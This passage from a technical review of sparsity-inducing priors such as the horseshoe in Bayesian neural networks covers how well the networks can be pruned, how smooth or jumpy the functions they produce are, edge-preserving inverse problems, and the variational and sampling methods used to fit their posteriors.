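If a few units hold most of the variance, deleting the others should hardly change the function. Under the horseshoe, the jth largest variance is typically about 1/j² on a relative scale. With these values, keeping only the 1% of units with the largest variances discards about 6% of the total variance in a network of 1,000 units, 0.6% with 10,000 and 0.06% with 100,000. By contrast, in a network with one output and equal prior variances, keeping the 1% of units with the largest output weights discards about 92% of the sum of squared weights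 at any width.

Lee, Ayed and colleagues proved in general that if a = 0, the share of the variance in the discarded units goes to zero in probability for any fixed fraction of units kept. For ReLU and similar activations, the average squared difference between the outputs of the full and pruned networks also goes to zero, provided that the expected total variance is finite and converges to the mean of the limiting total. The regularised horseshoe meets this condition if τ falls like 1/H. The plain horseshoe does not, because its expected total variance is infinite, so only the result in probability applies to it.

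One can also delete every unit whose variance is below a threshold ε. Under the horseshoe with τ = π/(2H), this leaves about 1/√ε units and discards an expected variance of √ε. For example, ε = 0.01 keeps about 10 units and discards an expected variance of 0.1, while ε = 0.0001 keeps about 100 and discards 0.01. The bound on the pruning error grows with depth because errors from earlier layers carry through to later ones.

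To check the predicted rates, the researchers simulated networks of depth three with 2,000 units per layer. They used the generalised BFRY prior, which lets small and large variances follow different power laws. For three settings of the power law for small variances, theory predicted that the error would fall like ε to the power 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. The measured exponents were 0.49, 0.69 and 0.92.

### Pruning after training

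These theorems describe networks drawn from the prior, but training could spread the variance over more units or concentrate it further. Lee, Ayed and colleagues therefore trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers of 2,000 units on two sets of small grey-scale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). Each set has ten classes, 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

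They trained the networks in two ways. In the first, they added the negative log prior to the training loss as a penalty and found a single set of weights. In the second, they drew 25 sets of weights with stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which estimates gradients from small batches of data, and averaged the predictions. In each layer, they then deleted the units with the smallest variances or, for the equal-variance prior, the smallest outgoing weights. The table gives the test accuracy on MNIST, averaged over five runs.

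| Units left per layer | Penalty, equal variances | Penalty, horseshoe | Sampling, equal variances | Sampling, horseshoe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 97.4% | 97.9% | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| 400 | 95.6% | 97.9% | 13.1% | 97.9% |
| 200 | 71.7% | 97.9% | 10.0% | 97.7% |
| 100 | 23.9% | 97.9% | 9.7% | 97.6% |
| 40 | 12.1% | 64.2% | 9.5% | 88.0% |
| 30 | 10.4% | 44.1% | 9.5% | 89.3% |

The horseshoe networks lost almost no accuracy when 95% of their units were removed, while the equal-variance networks fell most of the way to the 10% expected from guessing. The pattern was the same on Fashion-MNIST. With 100 units left per layer, the penalised horseshoe network scored 88.5% and the equal-variance network scored 19.6%. With sampling, the scores were 87.3% and 10.0%.

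The evidence that the horseshoe improves unpruned accuracy is much weaker. When the priors were used as penalties, its advantage was half a percentage point on MNIST and 0.7 points on Fashion-MNIST. With sampling, the gaps were 7.6 and 7.1 points, but the equal-variance prior had reached 97.4% on MNIST as a penalty. The equal-variance prior's low score under sampling may be due to the sampler or the strength of the prior as much as the lack of sparsity.

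The penalised networks are also not ordinary MAP estimates. The published objective averages the loss over the training images but gives the log prior a weight of 0.2, whereas Bayes' rule would give it 1/60,000. If the code follows the formula, the prior's weight is 12,000 times too large, which could make the networks easier to prune.

The generalised BFRY prior did about as well as the horseshoe until only 40 units per layer remained. At 30 units on MNIST, its accuracy varied less between penalised runs, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points compared with 10.9 for the horseshoe. The researchers suggest that its lighter tail explains the difference. With sampling, its accuracy varied more than the horseshoe's, with a standard deviation of 11.2 points compared with 3.6.

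To look for signs that individual units had learned different features, they also found the five images that most activated each of the eight most important units in the first layer. In the penalised equal-variance network trained on MNIST, four of the eight units responded to nearly the same images, while the units of the sparse networks were more varied. In the sampled networks, the choice of prior made no noticeable difference to these images.

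The sampled networks did differ in a further test, in which the researchers selected the first-layer units that were most active on a new data set and trained a small classifier on their activations. The classifier generalised well when the units came from the horseshoe or generalised BFRY networks. When they came from the equal-variance network, its accuracy did not improve with more training images.

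On CIFAR-10, the researchers used the priors as penalties in a small convolutional network, which applies the same weights to different parts of an image. Before pruning, the horseshoe network was 69.7% accurate and the equal-variance network was 70.6% accurate. After they removed a tenth of the prunable units, the horseshoe network was more accurate, at 69.5% against 68.3%, and its lead grew with further pruning.

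## Do sparse weights make functions smoother or rougher?

Sparse weights can make a function smoother or rougher, depending on the activation, which layer has the heavy-tailed scales, and the width of the slab. Most of the weights are tiny and add little more than a gentle slope, but the few large ones can make the function very steep in places. Large first-layer weights produce near-jumps between flatter stretches in tanh networks, while large weights in ReLU networks produce sharp corners. A slab limits how steep the near-jumps and how sharp the corners can get.

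### A single tanh unit

In *Edge-preserving Bayesian neural networks via hierarchical sparsity-promoting priors*, Habscheid and Glaubitz (2026) explain the near-jumps with a single unit, a·tanh(w(x − ξ)). Its output goes from −a to a around x = ξ. Since tanh(2) is 0.96, nearly all the change happens within 2/|w| of ξ. As |w| grows, the curve approaches a jump of height 2a.

For a network with one input and 1,000 tanh units, the table gives the expected number of incoming weights above each size under two priors.

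| Incoming weight above | Transition ends within this distance of ξ | Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | Horseshoe, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 920 | 370 |
| 1 | 2 | 317 | 50 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.5 |

On the interval from −1 to 1, the 630 horseshoe units with weights below 0.1 are almost straight lines, and so is their sum. About five other units are steep enough to look like steps. The Gaussian network has no steps, but six times as many of its units bend noticeably across the interval.

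Output weights change only the height of a transition, so a visible jump needs a unit with a large incoming weight and an output weight much larger in magnitude than the others. If every unit is steep but no output weight is much larger than the rest, the function has many small steps and resembles a random walk. *Bayesian neural network priors for edge-preserving inversion* (Li, Dunlop and Stadler, 2021) illustrates this with units that are exact steps.

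They also proved that in networks of finite width, if the weights before the last layer are heavy-tailed, the slope of the function at any fixed point is heavy-tailed too, even if the last layer is Gaussian. Over a tiny distance δ the function changes by about δ times its slope, so an extreme slope looks like a jump. If the weights have a finite k-th moment (the average of their k-th power), so does the slope. Gaussian weights therefore give slopes with finite moments of every order.

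Their definition of heavy-tailed covers any tail heavier than an exponential. This includes the product of three Gaussian numbers, so the slopes of a Gaussian network with two hidden layers can also be heavy-tailed in this sense. Moments better distinguish these slopes from Cauchy-like ones, which have an infinite mean.

The proof also requires the activation's slope to stay above some positive constant, which excludes both tanh and ReLU. Li and colleagues suggest meeting this condition by adding a small multiple of the input to the activation. Without that addition, a steep tanh unit affects the function's slope at x only if the unit's transition lies close to x, so the slope there depends on the biases as well as the weights.

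### Corners in ReLU networks

A ReLU unit only changes the function's slope at one point, so a near-jump takes two units that make large, opposite slope changes close together. A prior that draws the units independently rarely produces such a pair.

A horseshoe ReLU network has as many bends as a Gaussian one, but most of them are too slight to see. Sahs and colleagues measure roughness by the sum of the squared slope changes. In a network with H = 1,000 hidden units, standard Gaussian incoming weights and biases, and Gaussian output weights with variance 1/H, this sum is close to 1, and the sharpest bend typically accounts for about 3% of it. If the output weights instead have a horseshoe prior with τ = π/(2H), the median roughness is similar, at 1.4, but the sharpest bend accounts for 63% on average. The roughness also varies far more between draws, exceeding 40 in about a tenth of them.

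Parhi, Bohra and colleagues (2024), in *Random ReLU Neural Networks as Non-Gaussian Processes*, analysed a model in which the number of bends is random too. With one input, bends occur at uniformly random positions, with a fixed average number per unit of length, whereas in an ordinary network most bends fall near the origin. The slope changes by an independent random amount at each bend, and the function's value and slope are both zero at the origin.

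The covariance of their random function depends on the slope changes only through their mean square multiplied by the density of bends. One bend per unit of length with a mean-square slope change of 1 gives the same covariance as 100 bends with a mean square of 0.01. In both cases, the function's spread grows as the distance from the origin to the power 3/2, so the spread increases by a factor of about 2.8 when the distance doubles. Measures based on covariance therefore cannot be used to distinguish a function with a few sharp corners from one with many slight bends, although the two look quite different.

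The difference can persist as the density of bends goes to infinity. If the slope changes are Gaussian and scaled down appropriately, the limit is a Gaussian process, and with one input its slope varies continuously, without corners. If the slope changes follow a stable distribution with index between 1 and 2, the limit is not Gaussian, and its slope still jumps although the function itself is continuous. Parhi and colleagues simulated networks with two inputs and found that those with index 1.25 still looked piecewise linear at the highest density they tried, while the Gaussian ones looked like a Gaussian process.

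Their theory requires slope changes to have a finite mean, which excludes Cauchy and horseshoe output weights. The regularised horseshoe meets this requirement because its slab makes the mean finite.

### How the slab limits slopes

The slab gives the largest weights approximately a Gaussian prior with standard deviation c. If it applies to the incoming weights of tanh units, it limits how narrow a transition can be. With c = 2, even a unit with a very large local scale has a 95% chance of an incoming weight between −3.9 and 3.9, in which case its transition extends at least 0.5 on either side of ξ. If the slab applies to the output weights instead, it limits the height of the transitions but not their steepness.

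Even with the less strict Student-t slab that Piironen and Vehtari used, a weight exceeds 100 only about once in a million draws when the local scale is very large.

For a wide ReLU network with a regularised horseshoe on its output weights and standard Gaussian incoming weights and biases, the slope at any point has a standard deviation of √(cτH/2). With τ = 1/H and c = 2, the standard deviation is 1. Quadrupling c doubles it, and removing the slab makes it infinite.

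In *Structured Variational Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks with Horseshoe Priors*, Ghosh, Yao and Doshi-Velez (2018) compared functions sampled from horseshoe priors with and without a slab. They drew five functions each from tanh networks with 50, 500 and 5,000 units, using the same underlying Gaussian numbers for both priors so that only the scales differed. The regularised horseshoe, whose slab width was random with a median of about 1.9, gave smoother functions. The comparison is visual and uses few samples, but it agrees with the calculation for a single unit.

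### Do near-jumps become real jumps?

A finite tanh network is always continuous because it is a sum of continuous units, but its infinite-width limit can be discontinuous. Soto (2024) studied this limit in *Wide stable neural networks*, for networks whose weights and biases are all independent draws from a stable distribution with index α.

The main theorem for one hidden layer covers activations that grow more slowly than a straight line. If the activation also has a bounded slope, as tanh does, and the network has one input, then the integral

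∫∫ |f(x) − f(y)|ᵖ / |x − y|^(sp+1) dx dy

over any bounded interval is finite for every smoothness s below 1 and every power p below α, provided that p is above 1/(1 + s). The integral is finite only if the differences between nearby values shrink fast enough, and a larger s demands faster shrinking. This property is called fractional smoothness, because s can lie between 0 (no requirement on differences) and 1 (roughly, one derivative).

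A function with a clean jump can pass this test only if sp is below 1. For α = 1.5, we can choose s = 0.9 and p = 1.4, which gives sp = 1.26 and rules out jumps. For Cauchy weights, α = 1, so s, p and their product are all below 1, and the theorem does not rule out jumps.

With one input and α above 1, Soto also bounds how fast the function can change. The function is Hölder-continuous with any exponent r below 1 − 1/α, so over a distance δ it changes by at most a constant times δʳ. For α = 1.5, r can be almost 1/3, so reducing the distance by a factor of 1,000 reduces the bound by nearly a factor of 10. As α approaches 1, the exponent falls to zero and the guarantee disappears. A horseshoe with a separate scale for every weight is exactly at this borderline because it has a Cauchy-like tail. The continuity result does not apply to functions with two or more inputs.

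Soto considers it unlikely, on empirical grounds, that the Cauchy limit is Hölder-continuous. For tanh units and one input, though, the limit appears to be at least continuous. It is a sum of units whose output weights have random signs and fall roughly like 1/j, where j is the unit's rank. Each unit only rises or only falls, so the sum of all the units after the j-th stays within a band of order 1/√j along the whole line. Adding these units therefore cannot create a true jump, and any apparent jump in a plot is a very steep ramp.

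The theorem excludes ReLU because ReLU grows linearly. For ReLU networks without biases, the limit that Favaro and colleagues found bends only at zero in each input. The same heavy-tailed weights can therefore produce near-jumps with tanh and almost straight lines with ReLU.

### Recovering edges from blurred data

Steep transitions are useful when the true function has edges. Li and colleagues tested this on inverse problems, which involve recovering an unknown function from indirect, noisy measurements. In the first, they blurred a function on the interval from −1 to 1 with a Gaussian of standard deviation 0.03 and measured the result at 50 points with noise of standard deviation 0.05.

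They compared three priors on tanh networks with three hidden layers of 50, 50 and 100 units. The table gives total absolute error relative to the size of the true function. The paper does not label the units, but the figures only make sense as percentages.

| Prior on the weights | Average of best fits | Posterior mean from sampling | Average error of single posterior samples |
|---|---|---|---|
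| Gaussian in all layers | 8.4 | 8.1 | 8.6 |
| Cauchy, with a Gaussian last layer | 5.9 | 5.7 | 6.5 |
| Cauchy in all layers | 5.5 | 4.7 | 5.6 |

Most of the improvement came from heavy-tailed priors on the weights before the last layer, which fits the analysis of a single unit. The reconstructions with Gaussian priors were smooth where the true function jumped, but Li and colleagues describe the differences between the best fits as rather small. They started the sampler at a best fit and warn that, even with five million samples, it may have explored only the neighbourhood of one or a few local optima.

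In the second problem, they recovered a two-dimensional image from measurements on a 14 × 14 grid. The Cauchy networks again reproduced the edges better, and the uncertainty was largest there. The network with Cauchy weights in every layer recovered a region of steadily changing brightness better than the network with a Gaussian last layer did. Most of the weights in the best-fitting Cauchy networks were close to zero.

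### Where the jumps fall

Li and colleagues noticed that their random functions varied most near the origin. Habscheid and Glaubitz trace this to the biases. A first-layer unit tanh(wx + b) has its transition at x = −b/w. If the bias is independent of the weight, a very large weight makes this ratio small, so the steepest transitions cluster near the origin. With w = 100, the transition lies more than 0.1 from the origin only 6% of the time if the bias is standard Cauchy, and almost never if it is standard Gaussian.

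They considered drawing each bias so that its unit's transition is equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval. This spreads the jumps evenly, but every unit then has a transition inside the interval, and the functions look too busy. Their fitting method also requires the bias to be Gaussian given its scale, and under this scheme it no longer is.

Their solution is to give a unit's bias the same random scale as its incoming weights:

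w | λ, τ ~ N(0, τ²λ²) and b | λ, τ ~ N(0, q²τ²λ²).

The bias ratio q is a constant that the user chooses. (The paper calls it c, but it is unrelated to the slab.) The scale τλ cancels in −b/w, so the transitions follow a Cauchy distribution of width q, like the bends in a Gaussian network. A unit can therefore be extremely steep without its transition moving towards the centre.

A larger bias ratio q spreads the transitions more evenly but leaves fewer useful units, meaning those with a transition inside the input interval. On the interval from −1 to 1, transitions are 1 + 1/q² times as dense at the centre as at the edges, and a fraction (2/π) arctan(1/q) of them fall inside. For q = 1, transitions are twice as dense at the centre and half fall inside. For q = 2, they are 1.25 times as dense at the centre and 30% fall inside. For q = 10, the placement is almost even, but only 6% fall inside.

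Habscheid and Glaubitz describe the shared scale as new among edge-preserving networks. Horseshoe networks already had the form corresponding to q = 1, since Ghosh and colleagues include the bias in the group of weights that shares a unit's scale.

### Fitting one variance at a time

The rest of the hierarchical prior resembles the horseshoe, but the variance of each weight or group comes from a generalised gamma distribution. Depending on the settings, the weights have a Laplace, Student-t or Cauchy distribution, among others. No setting gives the horseshoe, and the Cauchy lacks the horseshoe's infinite peak at zero.

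The hierarchy makes it easier to find a best fit. The algorithm alternates between training the network with the variances fixed, which is ordinary weight decay with a separate strength for each weight, and updating the variances with the weights fixed. For Student-t priors, the second step has an exact formula. When each weight has its own variance, it is

new variance = (ϑ + w²/2) / (β + 3/2),

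where ϑ sets the scale and 2β is the number of degrees of freedom.

Under this formula, large weights feel only a weak pull towards zero during training. The pull on a weight w is w divided by its variance. With ϑ = 1 and β = 1, a weight of 1 has a variance of 0.6 and a pull of 1.7. A weight of 10 has a variance of 20.4 and a pull of 0.49, and a weight of 100 has a pull of only 0.05. Under a Gaussian prior with a fixed variance, the pull would grow in proportion to the weight.

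### Denoising, deblurring and a shock wave

Habscheid and Glaubitz compared their prior, which uses Student-t weights with two degrees of freedom, with a standard Gaussian prior and a Cauchy prior of scale 0.1. The Student-t tails are lighter than the Cauchy's and just too light to give a non-Gaussian limit in wide networks. The networks had tanh units, and the denoising networks had four hidden layers of 64 units.

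For each prior they trained 50 networks from different random starting points and used the spread between them to measure uncertainty. Such an ensemble is a collection of best fits, not a sample from the posterior, and they acknowledge that its spread depends partly on the optimiser.

The denoising problem was to recover a piecewise constant function from 50 observations with noise of standard deviation 0.1. In the deblurring problem, the function was piecewise smooth and the observations were also blurred. The table gives the relative error of the average prediction and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which penalises both inaccurate predictions and misplaced confidence. Lower values are better for both.

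| Prior | Denoising error | Denoising CRPS | Deblurring error | Deblurring CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 12.8% | 0.061 | 19.7% | 0.104 |
| Cauchy | 11.6% | 0.048 | 86.3% | 0.488 |
| Hierarchical | 11.1% | 0.038 | 14.8% | 0.069 |

The hierarchical prior did best on all four measures, but its lead in denoising error was small. Its advantage came from averaging networks that made different mistakes, which partly cancelled out. Individually, these networks had an average error of 16.6% in denoising, compared with about 13% for the other two priors, and 24.9% in deblurring, compared with 20.8% for the Gaussian. Averaging helped the Cauchy prior little in denoising because its networks were nearly identical.

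The results depended heavily on the starting weights. In the table, the hierarchical networks start from weights drawn from their prior, and the others start from the software's default. When the hierarchical networks started from the default instead, their denoising error rose to 19.2%, worse than the Gaussian's. When the Cauchy ensemble started from weights drawn from its own prior, its error was 149%.

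The Cauchy networks' failure at deblurring is hard to attribute to the prior, because Li and colleagues got their best results from Cauchy weights on a similar problem, though with a wider Cauchy distribution, a different network and half as much noise. Habscheid and Glaubitz did not tune their own prior or the networks for deblurring, and even the hierarchical reconstruction blurred the edges.

They also checked how often the denoising ensembles' intervals contained the true function. The Cauchy intervals were too narrow and the hierarchical ones too wide. The root-mean-square gap between intended and actual coverage was about 37 percentage points for the Cauchy prior and 20 for the hierarchical one. The Cauchy prior was more competitive in accuracy at noise levels of 0.05 or less.

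The last test was to recover the disc-shaped starting state of a rotating wave from 484 noisy measurements taken one unit of time later. The wave follows a type of equation whose solutions can develop jumps, known as shocks. Habscheid and Glaubitz trained ten networks and discarded one whose optimisation had failed. The average prediction had an error of 21.1% for the starting state and 7.8% for the later state, and both the errors and the uncertainty were concentrated at the edge of the disc. They did not run the Gaussian or Cauchy priors on this problem, so the test shows that the method can handle a nonlinear problem in two dimensions, but not that the prior is better than the alternatives.

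### When a jump is a fault

Images and shock waves have real edges, and a prior that rules out steep transitions will blur them or add false oscillations nearby. But in most regression problems, a jump between two observations is only one of many ways to fit them. Suppose we observe 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. A tanh unit with an incoming weight of 100, together with a constant, fits both points if its transition lies anywhere between about 0.02 and 0.98. The prediction at x = 0.5 is then almost always close to 0 or 1, depending on where the transition lies, which the data do not determine.

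Averaging over the posterior turns these jumps into a gradual ramp with wide error bands. A single best fit puts each jump at one position, which can move if the data change slightly. Ghosh and colleagues cite this kind of sensitivity as their reason for adding a slab when data are scarce.

The spacing of the observations gives a rough guide to the slab width. If observations are 0.1 apart, a unit with an incoming weight above 40 can fit its whole transition between two neighbours, where a steeper transition would fit the data equally well. A slab of width 10 on the incoming weights makes such weights very rare but still allows transitions that extend only 0.2 on either side of ξ.

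## How is the posterior computed, and can the method undo the sparsity?

The exact posterior of a horseshoe network has no closed form, so published results come from an approximation or a sampler. A poor method can leave active some units the exact posterior would shrink, or switch off units the exact posterior would keep.

### The funnel

The main difficulty is that, under the horseshoe, each weight's plausible range narrows as its scale τλ falls. 95% of weights lie within about 20 of zero when the scale is 10, but within 0.002 when it is 0.001. A plot of the weight against the logarithm of the scale looks like a funnel with a very thin neck, and a sparse posterior has most of its units in the neck.

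Hamiltonian Monte Carlo moves in small steps and becomes unstable if a step is longer than about twice the narrowest standard deviation. At a scale of 0.001, the steps must be shorter than about 0.002, so the sampler needs about 5,000 steps to travel a distance of 10 in the wide part of the funnel. With longer steps, it can miss the funnel's neck, where units are off.

Ghosh and colleagues warn that variational inference can produce a fit that is not sparse at all if the approximation is factorised, meaning that it treats weights and scales as independent. If a unit has 50 incoming weights whose fitted spread matches the unit's scale, halving the scale without changing the weights adds about 40 to the Kullback–Leibler penalty, because all 50 weights are then too large for the scale. The optimiser can therefore shrink the unit only by reducing the scale and the weights together, in small steps.

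### The non-centred form

The usual remedy is to rewrite the weights of a unit as

w = τλβ, with β ~ N(0, I).

The vector β has one standard Gaussian entry for each weight. (The regularised horseshoe uses λ̃ in place of λ.) The non-centred form leaves the prior on w unchanged but makes β and λ independent under the prior. Halving λ halves all 50 weights and changes the penalty by less than 1. Reducing λ by a factor of 1,000 adds only about 6. Shrinking 50 independent standard Gaussian weights by the same factor would add about 320, because each weight adds its own penalty.

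Conditioning on the data brings back some of the dependence between β and the scale. If fitting the data requires a weight of 1, β must be 2 when the scale is 0.5 and 0.1 when the scale is 10. The non-centred form therefore helps most with units that aren't needed to fit the data, which are the majority in an oversized network.

### Why there is no single best fit

Weight decay finds the most probable weights under a Gaussian prior. The same search has no sensible answer under the plain horseshoe, because its density is infinite at zero. Setting any one weight to exactly zero makes the posterior density infinite, even if the resulting network fits the data badly, so the density cannot be used to rank networks that have a zero weight.

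When a unit's weights share a scale, the prior density has a steeper spike at zero. If a unit has 50 weights that are already close to zero, halving all of them multiplies their joint prior density by about 2⁴⁹, or 560 trillion. Adding a slab does not flatten the spike, because it affects only the largest weights. Although the density is infinite at zero, the spike has very little volume, so the infinite density does not imply a large probability, and averages over the posterior still make sense.

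In the non-centred form, the joint density of β and λ is finite, so a search for its peak can succeed. But the peak generally moves if the model is rewritten in other variables, so the resulting network depends partly on which variables are used. The Student-t prior used for block-wise training in the previous section avoids the horseshoe's infinite spike at zero.

### A variational fit, step by step

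Ghosh and colleagues approximate the whole posterior instead. They first split the half-Cauchy distribution into two simpler steps, with an extra variable η for each local scale:

λ² | η ~ Inv-Gamma(1/2, 1/η), with η ~ Inv-Gamma(1/2, 1).

Inv-Gamma(p, r) is the inverse-gamma distribution, whose density at v is proportional to v^(−p−1) e^(−r/v). Averaging over η recovers the half-Cauchy exactly. The researchers use the split because common approximating distributions fit the half-Cauchy's heavy tail poorly, and a Cauchy approximation makes the gradients very noisy. They treat the global scale the same way.

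In the simplest version of the approximation, every entry of β has an independent Gaussian distribution, the squared scales λ² and τ² have log-normal distributions, and each η has an inverse-gamma distribution.

In each round of training, the algorithm first draws the scales, then draws each unit's pre-activation directly instead of drawing the individual weights. Given the scales, the pre-activation is τλ times a Gaussian with mean Σⱼ mⱼzⱼ and variance Σⱼ sⱼ²zⱼ², where zⱼ is the j-th input to the unit and mⱼ and sⱼ are the fitted mean and standard deviation of βⱼ. For a layer with 1,200 inputs and 1,200 units, this takes 1,200 random numbers per example instead of about 1.4 million, and it makes the gradients less noisy.

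The algorithm passes these numbers through the network and uses the gradient of the variational objective to update the means and variances. It then holds them fixed and updates each η with an exact formula:

q(η) = Inv-Gamma(1, 1 + E[1/λ²]).

These two updates alternate until training ends.

The drawback of the split is that the approximation treats λ and η as independent. With no data, the best such approximation gives the local scale a median of 1.65 instead of the half-Cauchy's 1. The approximation puts about 0.5% of its probability above 10 and almost none below 0.1, while the half-Cauchy puts about 6% in each region. The data can still move the whole distribution towards zero, but the approximation poorly represents uncertainty about whether a unit is on or off.

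### Which dependencies the approximation keeps

Ghosh and colleagues describe four families of approximation, which differ in how they treat β and its relation to the local scales.

| Family | Distribution of β | Can β depend on the local scales? |
|---|---|---|
| Factorised | Independent Gaussians with separate variances | No |
| Tied | Independent Gaussians, all with variance 1 | No |
| Semi-structured | Gaussians with correlations within a layer | No |
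| Structured | Gaussians with correlations within a layer | Yes |

The tied family has about half as many parameters as the factorised one. On a gesture-recognition task, it nearly halved the training time and was only slightly less accurate. It can do worse in regression because it cannot easily represent a weight that the data determine precisely. To give a weight a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.01, it needs a scale of 0.01 and a β with mean 100, which adds 100²/2 = 5,000 to the penalty.

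In the structured family, the β vector and log λ² of unit k have a joint Gaussian distribution with covariance gₖ(Ψ + hhᵀ). The whole layer shares the diagonal matrix Ψ and the vector h, and each unit has its own scalar gₖ. With 13 inputs and 500 units, 530 numbers describe all these covariances, while the factorised family needs 7,500 variances.

This simplification limits what the structured family can represent. The correlation between an input's β and the local scale has to be the same in every unit, and different units remain independent. Ghosh and colleagues also found that they had to restrict the size of Ψ, h and the gₖ to get better predictions, but they offer no theory to justify this.

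### Similar predictions, different shrinkage

Ghosh and colleagues showed how much the non-centred form matters in a small classification test. They drew points from a square and labelled them using a known network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. They then fitted networks with 15 hidden units under a Gaussian prior, a centred horseshoe and a non-centred horseshoe.

All three networks predicted the labels accurately. The Gaussian network did not shrink any units towards zero, and the centred horseshoe failed to recover the true structure. The non-centred horseshoe pruned all but two units, and its advantage remained with 100 hidden units. Since the two horseshoe networks had the same prior, the difference between them must come from the computation. The experiment used only one data set with a nearly straight class boundary, so it does not show that the method finds the right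 number of units in general.

In a second comparison, Ghosh and colleagues used regression networks with 500 hidden units, far more than the data sets needed, and a regularised horseshoe prior in non-centred form. They fitted some networks with the factorised approximation and others with the structured one. The two approximations had similar test likelihoods, but the structured fits shrank the weights much more strongly among the 50 units with the smallest average weights. This shrinkage was consistent across five trials, while the factorised fits varied considerably from one random start to another.

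Both tests measured the size of each unit's average weights. A small average does not guarantee small weights, because a weight drawn from a standard Gaussian also averages zero. This matters particularly for the factorised fits, because Ghosh and colleagues report that the scales in these fits clearly separated useful units from the rest but did not shrink towards zero. The comparison also covers only the 50 smallest units, a tenth of each network, so it does not show how many units remained active.

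With 1,000 units, the structured approximation also fitted the sine curve more closely than the factorised one, so the extra dependence can affect the functions as well as the weights.

### Deciding which units to delete

Neither approximation sets a weight exactly to zero, so deleting units requires a threshold. Ghosh and colleagues delete a unit if

P(τλ < δ) > p₀,

where the probability comes from the fitted posterior. (Here p₀ is a probability, not the expected number of active coefficients.) They set p₀ = 0.9 and δ = 0.001, except on one large data set, where δ was 0.00001. The calculation is easy because the product of two log-normal scales is also log-normal.

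The rule accounts for uncertainty in a unit's scale. If the scale has a median of 0.0003 and its logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5, the probability that the scale is below 0.001 is 99%, and the rule deletes the unit. If the standard deviation is 1, the probability is 89%, and the rule keeps the unit. A rule based only on the median would treat both cases alike.

But the choice of δ is arbitrary, and its effect depends on the prior. In the 500-unit networks, the global scale τ had a half-Cauchy prior with scale 0.00001. If τ equals that value, a unit needs a local scale above 100 to exceed δ = 0.001. Only 0.6% of units drawn from the prior have a local scale that large, or about three in 500. A high rate of deletion therefore results partly from these settings.

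A fixed threshold also ignores the output weights, so rescaling a ReLU unit can push it below δ without changing the function. It is safer to delete the units and check how much the predictions change. When Ghosh and colleagues trained the pruned networks for another 20 passes through the data, the predictions did not improve much, which suggests the deletions had done little harm.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on small networks

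Sampling avoids the restrictions of a variational family, but it is practical only for fairly small networks. Ghosh and colleagues compared the structured approximation with a version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that adapts to the local curvature of the posterior. The two methods gave similar predictions for a network with ten hidden units and 20 observations. They doubt that the agreement would hold for larger networks and data sets.

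In their work on Dirichlet priors, Arnstad and colleagues sampled networks with 16 hidden units using the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that chooses the length of each path automatically. They wrote the input weights in non-centred form. To check convergence on simulated data with ten inputs, they ran four chains, each with 5,000 warm-up steps and 2,000 retained draws.

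The regularised horseshoe was almost as easy to sample as the Gaussian prior. With 100 observations, the reported ratio of divergent steps to draws was 0.007 for the horseshoe and 0.004 for the Gaussian. The Dirichlet horseshoe's ratio was 0.586, and still 0.186 with 500 observations. The non-centred form therefore does not remove every difficulty when a prior has several layers of scales.

The chains agreed much better on the network's outputs than on its weights. This is partly harmless, because many weight settings give the same function. Smaller steps and other changes to the sampler made the chains agree better on the weights without noticeably changing the predictions. But a count of active weights depends on the weights, so chains that agree well on the outputs can still give an unreliable count.

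### Sampling exact zeros

Another option is a spike-and-slab prior, which gives each weight a positive probability of being exactly zero. Standard Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needs a smooth density, so it cannot sample the resulting posterior directly. *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (Arnstad, Storvik and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a sampler that moves continuously and lets weights stick at zero.

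Their main version builds on the ZigZag sampler, in which every weight moves at speed 1, either up or down, and reverses direction at random times. If U is the negative log posterior and dᵢ is the current direction of weight i (+1 or −1), the rate of reversal is

max(0, dᵢ ∂U/∂wᵢ).

A weight never reverses direction while it moves towards higher posterior density, and it becomes more likely to reverse as the density falls more steeply. For a single weight with a standard Gaussian posterior, the chance of travelling from zero to 2 without reversing is e⁻², or about 14%. The sampler takes its draws from the path at random times.

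In the sticky version, a weight that reaches zero stops there for a random time and then continues in the same direction. The stopping time is exponential with rate

κ = π/(1 − π) × (slab density at zero),

where π is the prior probability that the weight is not zero. For a unit with 13 inputs, π = 0.1 and the slab they used, the average stop lasts 6.3 units of time. The fraction of time a weight spends at zero estimates the posterior probability that it is zero. With no data, this fraction is 1 − π, as it should be.

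Simulating the reversal times is the hard part, because the rate changes along the path. The sampler proposes times from a constant upper bound on the total rate and accepts each with a probability equal to the true rate divided by the bound. It constructs the bound over a short window from the rate and its slope at both ends. The bound is valid if the rate does not switch between curving upwards and curving downwards within the window, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network. The sampler can detect a failure only at the times it proposes, and it detected none in the regression experiments.

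Arnstad and colleagues first checked the method on linear regression with 20 inputs, where it agreed closely with a reliable existing sampler. They then tested tanh networks with one or three hidden layers of 50 units. The table gives the results for the Boston Housing data, averaged over five splits into training and test sets. The variational method uses independent distributions for the weights to approximate the same spike-and-slab posterior as the sticky sampler with π = 0.3.

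| Method | π | Zeros, one layer | Test error, one layer | Zeros, three layers | Test error, three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUTS, Gaussian prior | – | 0% | 2.86 | 0% | 2.73 |
| Sticky ZigZag | 0.3 | 67% | 2.97 | 69% | 2.90 |
| Sticky ZigZag | 0.1 | 86% | 3.07 | 89% | 2.99 |
| Variational | 0.3 | 86% | 3.27 | 88% | 3.62 |

The test error is the root-mean-square error, with standard errors of about 0.2 to 0.3. The sparse samples predicted slightly worse than the dense ones, but the differences were small compared with the variation between splits.

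The variational fit set far more weights to zero than the sampler did under the same prior, and it predicted worse. Factorised approximations can therefore exaggerate sparsity as well as undo it. Trippe and Turner found a similar effect under a Gaussian prior, where factorised inference switched off useful units.

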